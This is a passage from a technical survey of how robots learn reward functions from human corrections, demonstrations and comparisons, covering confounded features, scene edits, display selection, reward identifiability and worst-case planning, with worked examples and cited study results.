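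The researchers gave the robot plenty of data, with 52,326 comparisons labeled using a known true reward. The learned reward ranked 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, yet the policy trained on it fed the patient successfully only 60.3% of the time, compared with 99.0% for a policy trained on the true reward. The result was worse in a task where the robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The learned reward was 92.8% accurate, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the true reward.

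Tien and colleagues checked whether the robot had trained badly on a good reward by scoring both policies with the learned reward. The failing policy scored higher in every task, so the fault was in the reward rather than the training. The reward's accuracy on new comparisons was misleading because those comparisons came from the same process as the training comparisons and were confounded in the same way. They resembled scene A more than scene B. The guarantee that Xie and colleagues prove for their method has a similar limit, since it concerns how well a learned reward predicts a person's answers on comparisons like the ones in training.

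Giving the robot fewer features can help it learn the right objective. In a third task, where an arm had to reach a target, Tien and colleagues removed inputs that were irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles, and performance improved drastically. In the two-scene example, a robot without the feature E would learn the right lesson from a single push in scene A. But its designers would have to know in advance that nobody minds the right half of the table, and the robot could never learn that preference from someone who does. Losey and colleagues expect practical robots to need more features than the two or three in their studies, and each added feature is another possible explanation for a push.

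A weight can also stay undetermined because the teacher wasn't paying attention to its feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, while the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may be indifferent to the laptop or may just have been too busy to think about it. In their model the probability of a demonstrated trajectory $\xi$ is

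$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \Phi_i(\xi)\right),$$

where $\beta_i$ measures how reliably the person attends to feature $i$. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the weight $\theta_i$ drops out of the formula, and every value of it fits the demonstrations equally well.

Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and asks about them by name. They tested this with twelve people and a physical robot arm. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned, and after the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalized scale. The reward got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot. The difference between those two conditions was not significant.

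So watching the robot's behavior did not help these people see what it had failed to learn, although the researchers had told them all four objectives of the task. Naming the feature helped only a little, even though the robot always named the right one and the learning algorithm then treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature.

Looking for variation is a reasonable way to detect neglect, but it would probably miss confounding. If someone demonstrated the left route in scene A ten times, neither L nor E would vary, so both would look well taught.

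### Correcting the scene instead of the arm

The person in the two-scene example could also leave the arm alone and take the laptop off the table, which would make the straight route acceptable. L then drops from 1 to 0, while E stays at 1 because the arm still crosses the right half. If the robot applied the same update rule to this edit, its weights would become −0.5 and 0, and it would go around the laptop in both scenes.

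The consistent set also improves. If the person now considers the straight route best, they cannot strongly dislike the right half, so $\theta_E$ must be above −0.2. The original objection to the straight route still requires $\theta_L + \theta_E < -0.2$. These two conditions leave an area of 0.18, of which 0.14 gives correct behavior in scene B. The share of good candidates rises from 33% to about 78%, even though no one has seen scene B.

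Ngui and colleagues developed this idea into a method called FERRET. The robot repeats a fixed motion while the person edits the scene until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion doesn't change, its speed, length and posture can't be the reason for the edit. The researchers present such edits as a complement to pushes, which are still better for expressing preferences about the motion itself.

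FERRET learns from feature traces, which it takes from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020). In the original, a person moves the arm from a place where a feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to a place where it is weak. A neural network then learns to output a number that falls along the way. FERRET adds environment traces, in which an object moves while the arm keeps to its path.

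The experiments compared four models. FERL is the network from the earlier work. The Relational model takes the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, scores each relative position separately, and combines the scores with a soft maximum. Graph and SoftGraph work out the relations between objects inside the network. Ngui and colleagues compared each learned feature with the correct one across the space the arm could reach.

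When a laptop was the only object to consider, all four models learned from robot traces that the arm should avoid it, although Graph needed more data than the others. The researchers then put a cup next to the laptop. The arm didn't need to avoid the cup, but any trace that led away from the laptop also led away from the cup. With the cup there, none of the models learned from robot traces that the laptop was the object to avoid. When the researchers tested them with the laptop in a new position, they still gave high values to the area where the laptop and the cup had first stood.

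The Relational model learned a feature close to the correct one from environment traces, in which the laptop moved away and the cup stayed put. The model's design helps explain this result. Dragging the arm away changes the hand's position relative to both objects, but moving the laptop changes it relative to the laptop alone, so only one relation can account for the trace.

The other models did not benefit as much. FERL could not connect the feature to the laptop, and the two graph models marked far too large an area as one to avoid. The robot therefore needs both an unconfounded correction and a scene representation that treats the objects separately.

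In another test, the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues supplied robot traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. FERL has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both. The graph models had almost no error for the closed cup, which suggests they may be better suited than FERL to preferences that depend on an object's attributes, despite their trouble with the laptop and the cup.

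The researchers made all the traces themselves and ran five random seeds for each number of traces. They plan to study how users choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene, but have not yet done so. The lack of a user study matters for the result because the researchers knew which object to move. Someone who cleared away the laptop and the cup together would confound the two objects again.

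The tests also measured only the learned feature, and its weight could still be too small. Ngui and colleagues suggest that edits could also help with the weight. If a person moves the laptop only until the motion becomes acceptable, the stopping point would show how the person weighs avoiding the laptop against taking a longer path. They leave learning weights from such edits to future work.

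## How the choice of displayed cases decides what gets corrected

A person who edits the scene, as Ngui and colleagues propose, also changes which case is displayed. More often, the robot or its designers choose the cases, which limits what the person can correct.

### A rule for choosing displays

A robot normally displays the motion that scores best under its current objective. Suppose that in some scene every objective in the consistent set has the same best motion, and that the person's true objective is in the set. The robot then does what the person wants, the person leaves it alone, and the set stays as it was. A display can therefore remove an objective only if the surviving objectives would act differently in it. If $\Omega$ is the consistent set and $\xi^*_E(\theta)$ is the best motion in scene $E$ under weights $\theta$, the selection rule is to display $E$ only if

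$$\xi^*_E(\theta) \neq \xi^*_E(\theta') \quad \text{for some } \theta, \theta' \in \Omega.$$

Some scenes that pass this test rule out more objectives than others. Suppose a scene offers two routes, a share $p$ of the surviving objectives favors one, and all the survivors are equally likely. Learning which route the person wants then removes a share $2p(1-p)$ of the set on average, which is largest when the set splits evenly. In the two-scene example, after the first push, scene B would remove about 44% of the remaining weights on average. This calculation counts the person's silence as approval of the displayed route, but under the update rule for pushes, the robot would learn from scene B only if the arm went wrong there.

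Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, apply the same idea to a person who watches a robot and tries to work out its objective. They define the "behavior equivalence class" of a demonstration as the set of reward functions under which it is still optimal. Each demonstration puts a constraint on the robot's weights $w$:

$$w \cdot (\mu_{\text{shown}} - \mu_{\text{expected}}) \geq 0,$$

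where the two $\mu$ terms are the feature totals of the behavior on display and of some other behavior the person might have expected. If the person expected exactly what the robot did, the difference is zero and the constraint rules out nothing.

Their example is a delivery robot whose penalty for crossing mud equals the penalty for three actions. In the first scene it takes a two-action detour around the mud, which shows that the mud penalty is at least two actions. The viewer may then expect it to take a four-action detour in a second scene, but it drives through the mud, which shows that the penalty is at most four actions. More two-action detours could not have established that upper limit, just as the lamp's longer detour was needed to distinguish a laptop weight of −0.6 from one of −6. Newer work on teaching people about robots, such as *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous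 Examples* (2026), still converts each demonstration into this kind of constraint.

### Choosing examples that people can learn from

Researchers built many of these methods to help people predict what a robot will do, not to help them correct it, but the two goals are closely related. If a person wrongly assumes that a robot has learned the right objective, a scene where the learned objective and the right one lead to different motions also shows them the mistake.

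The method in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* has the robot simulate a person who is trying to infer its weights $\theta^*$. The simulated person starts with a belief $P(\theta)$ over many candidate weights and revises it after each example:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta).$$

The robot then builds its list of examples greedily:

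1. It computes its own best trajectory in each available environment.
2. It works out how the simulated person's belief would change after seeing each trajectory.
3. It adds the environment that makes $\theta^*$ most probable to the list.
4. It repeats the search, and stops after ten examples or when no further example would help.

The choice of cases depends heavily on what the designers assume about how people learn. For a learner who can rule out a candidate objective over any difference in behavior, the algorithm chose a single example, because every wrong candidate would have produced at least slightly different driving in it. Real people can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried five approximate models of human learning. The most successful one eliminates a candidate only if its trajectory is far enough from the displayed one. A human audience therefore needs to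 see cases in which the remaining wrong objectives would lead to visibly different driving.

The researchers recruited 191 people online to learn how a simulated car drives, and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After seeing the examples, each person predicted which of four trajectories the car would take in each of six new traffic situations. Their scores depended on whether they were right and how confident they were. Examples chosen with the best approximate model led to higher scores than the single example chosen for an exact learner (p = 0.025), but not significantly higher scores than eight random environments shown to another group (p = 0.23).

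The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03). It mattered much more whether people had seen each of the car's strategies. A merging car, for instance, can speed up and go in front of another car or slow down and go behind it. People who had seen only one of these strategies tended to think the car always used it, and they predicted the other case worse than people who had seen neither. When the researchers also made the algorithm cover every strategy, its examples beat the random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random examples that covered every strategy did not significantly beat the original random ones.

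Someone correcting a robot could easily make the same error. If every display shows the arm going around the laptop, the person may conclude that it always does, and so have no reason to ask for a scene with a longer detour.

### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

A robot that asks a person to choose between two motions can pick the pair that will teach it the most, or the pair that best shows the person what it already knows. The dish-stacking robot in *Here's What I've Learned* misled its onlooker because it considered only its own learning. Habibian and colleagues propose choosing the question $Q$ that maximizes

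$$I(\theta^*; q \mid Q) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*).$$

The first term is the information about the person's weights $\theta^*$ that the robot expects to gain from the answer $q$. In the second term, $z^*$ summarizes what the robot has learned. It consists of the average value of each feature in the motions the robot would now plan, and how much that value varies across its remaining candidate objectives. $b_H(z^*)$ is the probability that a person who saw the question would guess this summary correctly, and $\lambda$ sets how much that probability counts. The model assumes that people think the robot is uncertain about a feature if it differs between the two motions, and sure about it if it stays the same.

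Habibian and colleagues tested this assumption in an online survey. Fifty participants watched sets of three questions from a robot arm and rated, from 1 to 5, how well it understood three preferences: its height above the table, its distance from a ball, and whether it should finish above a bowl. Their average ratings matched what the robot knew. When it was unsure only about height, people rated its understanding of height lower than the other two, and when it was unsure about both height and the ball, they rated both lower than the bowl (p < .001). The researchers don't report what share of participants judged correctly. The survey also contained only questions designed to be revealing, so it doesn't show how much the design helped.

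A later study with ten people and a real robot arm did make that comparison. The researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, whatever the participants answered. After twelve questions designed only to gather information, people were undecided about whether the robot had learned each preference, even the ones it had learned. After twelve questions that balanced the two aims, they recognized that it had not learned which cup to pick up. In a second task, people could stop teaching once they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. People who saw the balanced questions typically stopped after about six, while those who saw the questions designed only to gather information answered all twelve.

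These results are encouraging, but the robot could represent the hidden fault. It had a feature for the choice of cup and presumably remained uncertain about it, so the cup could vary in its questions. Revealing questions should also expose some confident mistakes. If the robot has learned to stack dishes in the wrong place, both motions will show it stacking them there, and the person can object.

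### Testing what the person has understood

Even a well-chosen example fails if the viewer misreads it, so Lee and colleagues test people as they learn. The robot keeps a large sample of beliefs the person might hold about its reward. It updates the probability of each belief after every demonstration or test answer, then chooses its next example to correct the misunderstandings that remain likely. A person who predicts the robot's route incorrectly sees the right answer, then another demonstration aimed at the error, and then more tests until they get it right.

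The researchers compared three ways of teaching in two simulated tasks with 206 participants, and analyzed data from 204 of them. One group saw only demonstrations, a second also took tests and learned the right answers, and a third received extra demonstrations and tests as well. The median number of interactions was the same in all three groups. Participants then predicted the robot's route in six new environments, and the researchers measured regret, here the reward lost by following the participant's predicted route instead of the robot's.

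| Teaching method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and answers | 0.29 |
| The same, with extra demonstrations and tests after errors | 0.24 |

The full method reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = .027), mostly because of the harder task. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups, so a robot's designers can't rely on asking people whether they understand it. The participants predicted the robot's behavior but could not correct it. They might have predicted the behavior of a robot with a wrong objective just as well without recognizing that the objective was wrong.

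### Critical states and the mistakes they leave out

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, choose displays by how much the robot's next action matters. A state $s$ is critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the robot's estimate of the total reward that follows action $a$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. In a critical state, the best action is much better than a random one. An autonomous car on an empty road can steer slightly left or right without much consequence, but it has to brake when the car in front does.

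The researchers trained two policies for a simulated car. One had trained for longer and could handle some simple situations in which the other failed, although their overall crash rates were similar. Some of the 60 participants saw ten critical states from each policy, while others saw a one-minute rollout or the policies' behavior in random states. They then rated how likely they were to take control in a series of situations. Only those who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001).

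Critical states therefore seem to be better displays than random ones. But the worse policy also treated some harmless situations as critical, which gave people something to notice, and a missing state is harder to spot. In an earlier experiment with 72 people and the video game Pong, the researchers constructed displays with at most one error each. Compared with a correct display, people trusted the policy much less if the display showed it taking a wrong action (p < 0.0001), but not significantly less if the display only lacked a critical state. People may have taken control more often after seeing displays with missing or superfluous states, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11).

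This is a serious weakness, because a robot with the wrong objective will tend to leave out states that should be shown. In the two-scene example, the robot's learned weights put the two routes 0.8 apart in scene A, where it behaves well, and only 0.2 apart in scene B, where it carries the cup over the laptop. If the robot could display only the more critical scene, it would choose A, although the two scenes matter equally under the person's weights. The method Huang and colleagues used for the driving policies also relied on the robot in other ways. It drew candidate states from the policy's own driving and used the policy's internal features to group similar states before picking one from each group.

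Choosing displays by uncertainty has the same circularity. If a robot has no feature for laptops, its candidate objectives all treat a table with a laptop like an empty one, so the selection rule gives it no reason to display the laptop. If it has mistakenly eliminated the person's true objective, the remaining candidates may agree on the same wrong motion. A robot that keeps only its best estimate of the weights has no other candidates to compare it with. Such mistakes can still appear in a scene that the robot displays for another reason, but the selection rule does not target them.

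One way to address this is to let the person choose the cases. Brown and colleagues' two-environment proof depends on a tester who can choose them, and Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried a more practical version in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*. A teacher picks up an object to demonstrate where it belongs, and the robot indicates where it expects the object to go before the teacher places it. The teacher can then see the robot's wrong guesses in cases the robot did not choose.

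In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Some objects belonged in the nearest bin and others in the bin with the same shape. One version of the learner had no feature for shape, so it could never learn the second rule. When it displayed its guesses, teachers judged much more accurately how well it had learned that rule (p < 0.0001), although they gave more examples trying to teach it. Another version could represent both rules but started with a strong bias toward the nearest bin. Seeing its guesses led teachers to demonstrate more of the objects it was getting wrong, and it learned better.

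The teachers always worked without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The display also has to be easy to understand. In a follow-up with 17 students, a real robot indicated its guess by looking at a bin, and only the nine students who realized what the gaze meant taught it better as a result.

### How the robot's record changes the corrections

A person's response to a display also depends on how the robot has behaved before. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it placed colored shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could take hold of the arm at any time. Without intervention, the competent robot would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts and the incompetent one in 25%. The study also varied the arm's motion. Predictable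 motion took a short, efficient path, legible motion exaggerated the direction of the goal so that people could recognize it early, and illegible motion headed toward other holes first.

The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later. With predictable and legible motion, people did the opposite:

| Motion | Robot | Time until correction | Share of the path still ahead |
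|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Competent | 13.5 s | 14.2% |
| Predictable | Incompetent | 14.3 s | 4.6% |
| Legible | Competent | 13.6 s | 16.1% |
| Legible | Incompetent | 14.8 s | 4.4% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. They found no evidence that legible motion led to earlier corrections or helped people judge whether a correction was necessary. Their analysis treated repeated corrections by the same person as independent, so the timing differences may be less certain than the p-values suggest.

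They also report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures, compared with 2.8% of the competent robot's. This result is doubtful because it conflicts with another of their figures. The incompetent robot was due to fail in 48 of its 64 attempts, so people would have left about five failures uncorrected, along with at most 16 successes. Failures would then make up roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts, but the paper gives 4.1%. The numbers would fit much better if the labels for the two robots were reversed, which would mean people missed more of the competent robot's failures.

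If the timing result holds, it complicates the selection rule. A robot that chooses to display scenes in which its candidate objectives disagree will probably make more visible mistakes than one that displays routine scenes. People may come to see it as incompetent and wait longer before correcting it. The motion before the correction would then be poor evidence of what they want, so Wang and colleagues advise designers to learn mainly from the correction itself when a robot is incompetent.

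## What unlimited behavior would still leave open

A badly chosen set of displays leaves the robot with too little evidence. But even if the robot knew what the person would do in every situation in one environment, and could copy them perfectly there, it still might not know their reward function.

A reward function is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. Usually it is only partially identifiable, meaning that a set of candidates remains however much data the robot collects. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterizes the set of rewards that make a policy optimal. This set always includes a reward that is zero everywhere, because under that reward every policy is optimal, including the person's. A designer can exclude the zero reward by hand, but other members of the set are harder to rule out.

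### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a large family of changes to a reward that never change the best policy. Take any function $\psi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. Then add the change in potential to the reward for every step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s') - \psi(s).$$

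Here the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$. A reward that comes one step later is multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1. The robot gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole motion, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every route.

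An invented example with three states shows the effect. The arm begins at "start." From there, the action "straight" carries the cup over the laptop to "goal," and the action "around" carries it to "side," a point beside the laptop. The action "finish" then carries it from "side" to "goal." The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is −4 at "side" and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Person's reward | Added by the potential | Shaped reward |
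|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Around | −0.2 | 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6 | −3.8 |
| Finish | 0 | +4 | +4 |

Under the person's reward, the detour scores −0.2. Under the shaped reward it scores −3.8 + 0.9 × 4, which is also −0.2. The straight route scores −1 under both. A robot with the shaped reward therefore always goes around the laptop, even though its reward penalizes the first step of the detour almost four times as heavily as crossing the laptop. A push from the straight route to the detour improves the score by 0.8 under either reward, so no number of pushes could reveal which reward the robot has. The large difference between the individual numbers is harmless here, which is why researchers design some measures of reward distance to ignore shaping.

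Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than shaping it and multiplying it by a positive number may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### What each kind of data fixes

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of data. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward into data. If the true reward is $R^*$, the robot sees $f(R^*)$, and every reward $R'$ with $f(R') = f(R^*)$ fits equally well. They describe the use of the learned reward as another function $g$, which might compute the best policy. The data are good enough for that use if

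$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*).$$

Each kind of data thus determines the reward only up to a class of transformations, which matter only if they change the result the robot needs.

| Unlimited data from one environment | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All the best policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Behavior in which better actions are more likely, with a known kind of randomness | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
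| Noisy comparisons of whole motions | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for steps the robot can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of motions of any length, down to single steps | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

A correction resembles a comparison of whole motions, since the person prefers the corrected motion to the planned one. Skalse and colleagues found that comparisons with some mistakes in them can be more informative than perfectly reliable ones. If a person always prefers the detour, the robot learns only that the detour is better. But many learning methods assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. In the simplest version of that model, a person who assigns −1 to crossing the laptop would choose the detour about 69% of the time, and one who assigns −6 would choose it about 99.7% of the time. The robot could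 then infer the size of the weight from the rate of mistakes, which it can't do from a clean run past the laptop. This requires repeating the same comparison many times and knowing the exact pattern of mistakes, so it offers little practical help with a handful of pushes.

What people judge when they compare two segments of motion also matters. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question the usual assumption that people prefer whichever segment contains more reward. Under that assumption, people would prefer a car speeding toward a wall it has not yet hit to a car that escapes with a scrape. They propose that people instead judge how far each segment departs from the best decisions.

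If people judge this way, unlimited comparisons identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Knox and colleagues prove that the usual assumption gives no such guarantee in several settings, including tasks that can take different numbers of steps. In such tasks, if people compare only segments of equal length, a bonus added to every step changes both segments equally, so the comparisons can't reveal it. But a robot that earns the bonus may get more reward by never finishing. The new model also predicted people's actual preferences better in a grid-world task, although both models simplify what people do.

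Most of this ambiguity is harmless for a robot that only has to plan in the environment where it learned. Skalse and colleagues note an exception when the robot learns from perfectly reliable comparisons and its actions have uncertain outcomes. A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another, so the robot can't work out whether a risk is worth taking.

### When the dynamics change

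An environment's dynamics determine where each action leads. They can change when the arm carries a heavier load, or when designers move a robot from simulation to the real world. In the three-state example, suppose a faster motor lets the arm complete the detour with a single "around" command. The person still assigns −0.2 to that command and −1 to crossing the laptop.

A robot that stores its shaped reward by state and action now compares −3.8 for "around" with −1 for "straight," so it carries the cup over the laptop. In the old environment, "around" always led to "side," so the robot could not learn that −3.6 of that score came from arriving at "side" and not from the command itself. The robot no longer receives the +4 that used to offset the −3.6, because the arm never has to leave "side."

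A robot could store a separate reward for each place where an action might end. "Around" never led directly to "goal" during learning, so the robot could have learned any reward for that new step and still have fitted the data perfectly. If it applied the shaping formula to the step, it would get −0.2 and behave correctly.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever average reward is chosen for each action whose possible outcomes have changed, some reward function gives exactly those averages in the new environment and fits the behavior in the old environment as well as the true reward does. Old behavior alone therefore can't guarantee anything about the changed actions. The proof requires rewards that may depend on where an action ends. It shows only that such reward functions exist, so a learned reward may still transfer well if the learning algorithm happens to favor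 the right reward function.

### More environments and other discount factors

The person's behavior in the changed environment would also correct the robot. They still choose "around," so the reward for "around" must be above −1, which rules out −3.8. If $\psi$ is the potential at "side," this reward is $-0.2 + 0.9\,\psi$, so $\psi$ must be greater than about −0.89. Any higher value is still possible, but other environments could narrow the range.

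Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity about a reward into two kinds. They show that a learner can eliminate the first, which they call experimental, by choosing the right environments in which to observe behavior, and that in one of their settings a small number of environments is enough. The second kind, which they call representational, remains. It includes multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant, and they consider it superficial. For the general case, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the requirement as seeing optimal behavior across a class of environments that includes all possible dynamics, which is much more than a person provides by correcting one arm at one table.

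*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the ambiguity about the objective persists even when a person actively helps the robot learn, if the two share only one environment. The paper uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity.

A different discount factor can also expose a wrong reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the shaped reward gives the detour −3.8 + 0.5 × 4, or −1.8, and a robot using it would cross the laptop, though the person would still go around. If the reward depends only on the state and action, and the person's choices are random in a known way that makes better actions more likely, then complete behavior under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. But no one can set a person's discount factor, and people may not have one.

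Psychologists often find that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $1/(1+kt)$ as much. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person deciding whether to buy a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. With $k = 1$, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at first, so the person buys. Once they have the membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behavior of someone who discounts this way is not enough to identify the best policy.

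### Separating goals from mistakes

Someone who buys a gym membership and never uses it may want to exercise and lack discipline, or may just like having the membership. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of behavior can decide between such explanations without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $\pi$ and contains all the person's biases and mistakes:

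$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The robot may know $\pi$ perfectly, but it has to infer both $p$ and $R$. Any reward at all is possible, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. If a person pushes the arm away from the laptop, for example, at least four explanations fit:

- They dislike having cups over laptops and push sensibly.
- They want nothing, and their planner produces these pushes whatever the reward.
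- They value each push for its own sake and always do what is immediately rewarding.
- They love having cups over laptops and always choose the worst action for getting what they want.

All four predict the same pushes in every scene, so new environments don't help. If the robot can't rule out any reward, it can't do much to limit the possible damage. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible.

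Preferring the simplest explanation would do little to rule out the second, third and fourth explanations in the list. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The second and third need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest. The fourth needs little more than two minus signs added to the first, one for the planner and one for the reward.

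They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than these odd ones, because it must specify how strong each of the person's biases is. One experiment they cite found that irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include such details. This argument is a conjecture and is open to doubt. If people act by planning toward goals, the shortest description of their behavior may well include those goals, which would make the sensible explanation about as simple as the others. Even then, simplicity would give the robot almost no reason to choose a reward over its exact opposite.

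The weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the opposite reward. The update rule for pushes already relies on a stronger assumption, that each push is likely to be an improvement. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient. They call them normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behavior and can't come from observation alone. People often agree about one another's mistakes, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

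It is less clear how accurate the assumptions have to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe experiments in which a wrong model of human behavior led to large errors in the learned reward, and a better model reduced them. They also report that an attempt to learn the model from data ran into significant practical difficulties. In their view, no realistic model will be completely free of error.

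### Acting while several rewards remain

A robot does not have to pick one reward and trust it completely. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed a method for robots whose designers write the reward function themselves. A designer usually checks a reward in a few training environments, so the robot treats it as evidence about what the designer wants in those environments. If $\tilde\theta$ are the written weights and $\theta$ the true ones, the model is

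$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)]\right),$$

where $\xi$ is the motion the written weights produce in the training environment and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. The robot works backward from this to a probability for every possible $\theta$. If two sets of true weights would have produced the same behavior in training, it treats them as equally likely, even if the designer wrote down one of them. It then draws a sample of likely weights and plans for the worst of them:

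$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_{\theta} \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi).$$

The researchers tested this on simulated maps. The robot had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, which the true reward penalized but the designer had not considered. A robot that followed the written reward literally had no reason to avoid the lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same training behavior, so the cautious robot planned for the possibility that lava was bad and went around it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

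In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 numerical readings whose distribution depended on the terrain. It still avoided the lava much better than the literal robot when the designer's reward was a linear function of the raw readings. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, partly because it could mistake lava for the target. The designer was simulated in every version, so the experiments don't show whether real designers make the kinds of errors the method assumes.

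Caution also depends on having a safe alternative. In the two-scene example, the push in scene A shows only that the two weights add up to less than −0.2. In scene B, the worst possible score is −1.0 for the straight route and −1.2 for the right route. A robot planning for the worst would take the straight route and carry the cup over the laptop, because both routes look risky and the right one is longer.

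Another possible route avoids both the laptop and the right half but is three units longer, giving it a guaranteed score of −0.6.

| Route in scene B | Worst possible score | Worst possible regret | Regret under the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Long way around | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The cautious robot takes the long way. This avoids the laptop, but it costs 0.4 compared with the route the person would have chosen.

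Worst-case planning also requires a baseline for comparing scores. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that the robot will choose an option that scores zero under every candidate over any option that scores below zero under even one. Which option scores zero can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. They tried several baselines, and the average features of the training behavior worked best, probably because their test maps were so similar to the training maps.

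Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the idea of planning for the worst to any use of a learned reward. Their "feasible set" is the consistent set $\Omega$ under another name. For each possible decision $x$, the robot finds the largest loss that any reward in the set could cause, and it chooses the decision for which this loss is smallest:

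$$x^* \in \arg\min_x \max_{R \in \Omega} L(R, x).$$

For motion planning, the loss is regret, which also favors the long way around in scene B. The method also reports the size of the worst loss, so designers can tell when the feedback is too weak to rely on.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a simulated three-lane road containing balls, squares and triangles, which a person values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. They estimated how much the person prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left, for which the true value was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, the rewards that still fit implied values from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by up to 1.64.

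Even the better guarantee is weak. The range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback had not established which policy the person preferred. The method shows how little the robot has learned, but the robot still needs more feedback to decide well. The algorithm covers only this kind of comparison between two policies, and other uses, such as planning a motion, would need different algorithms.

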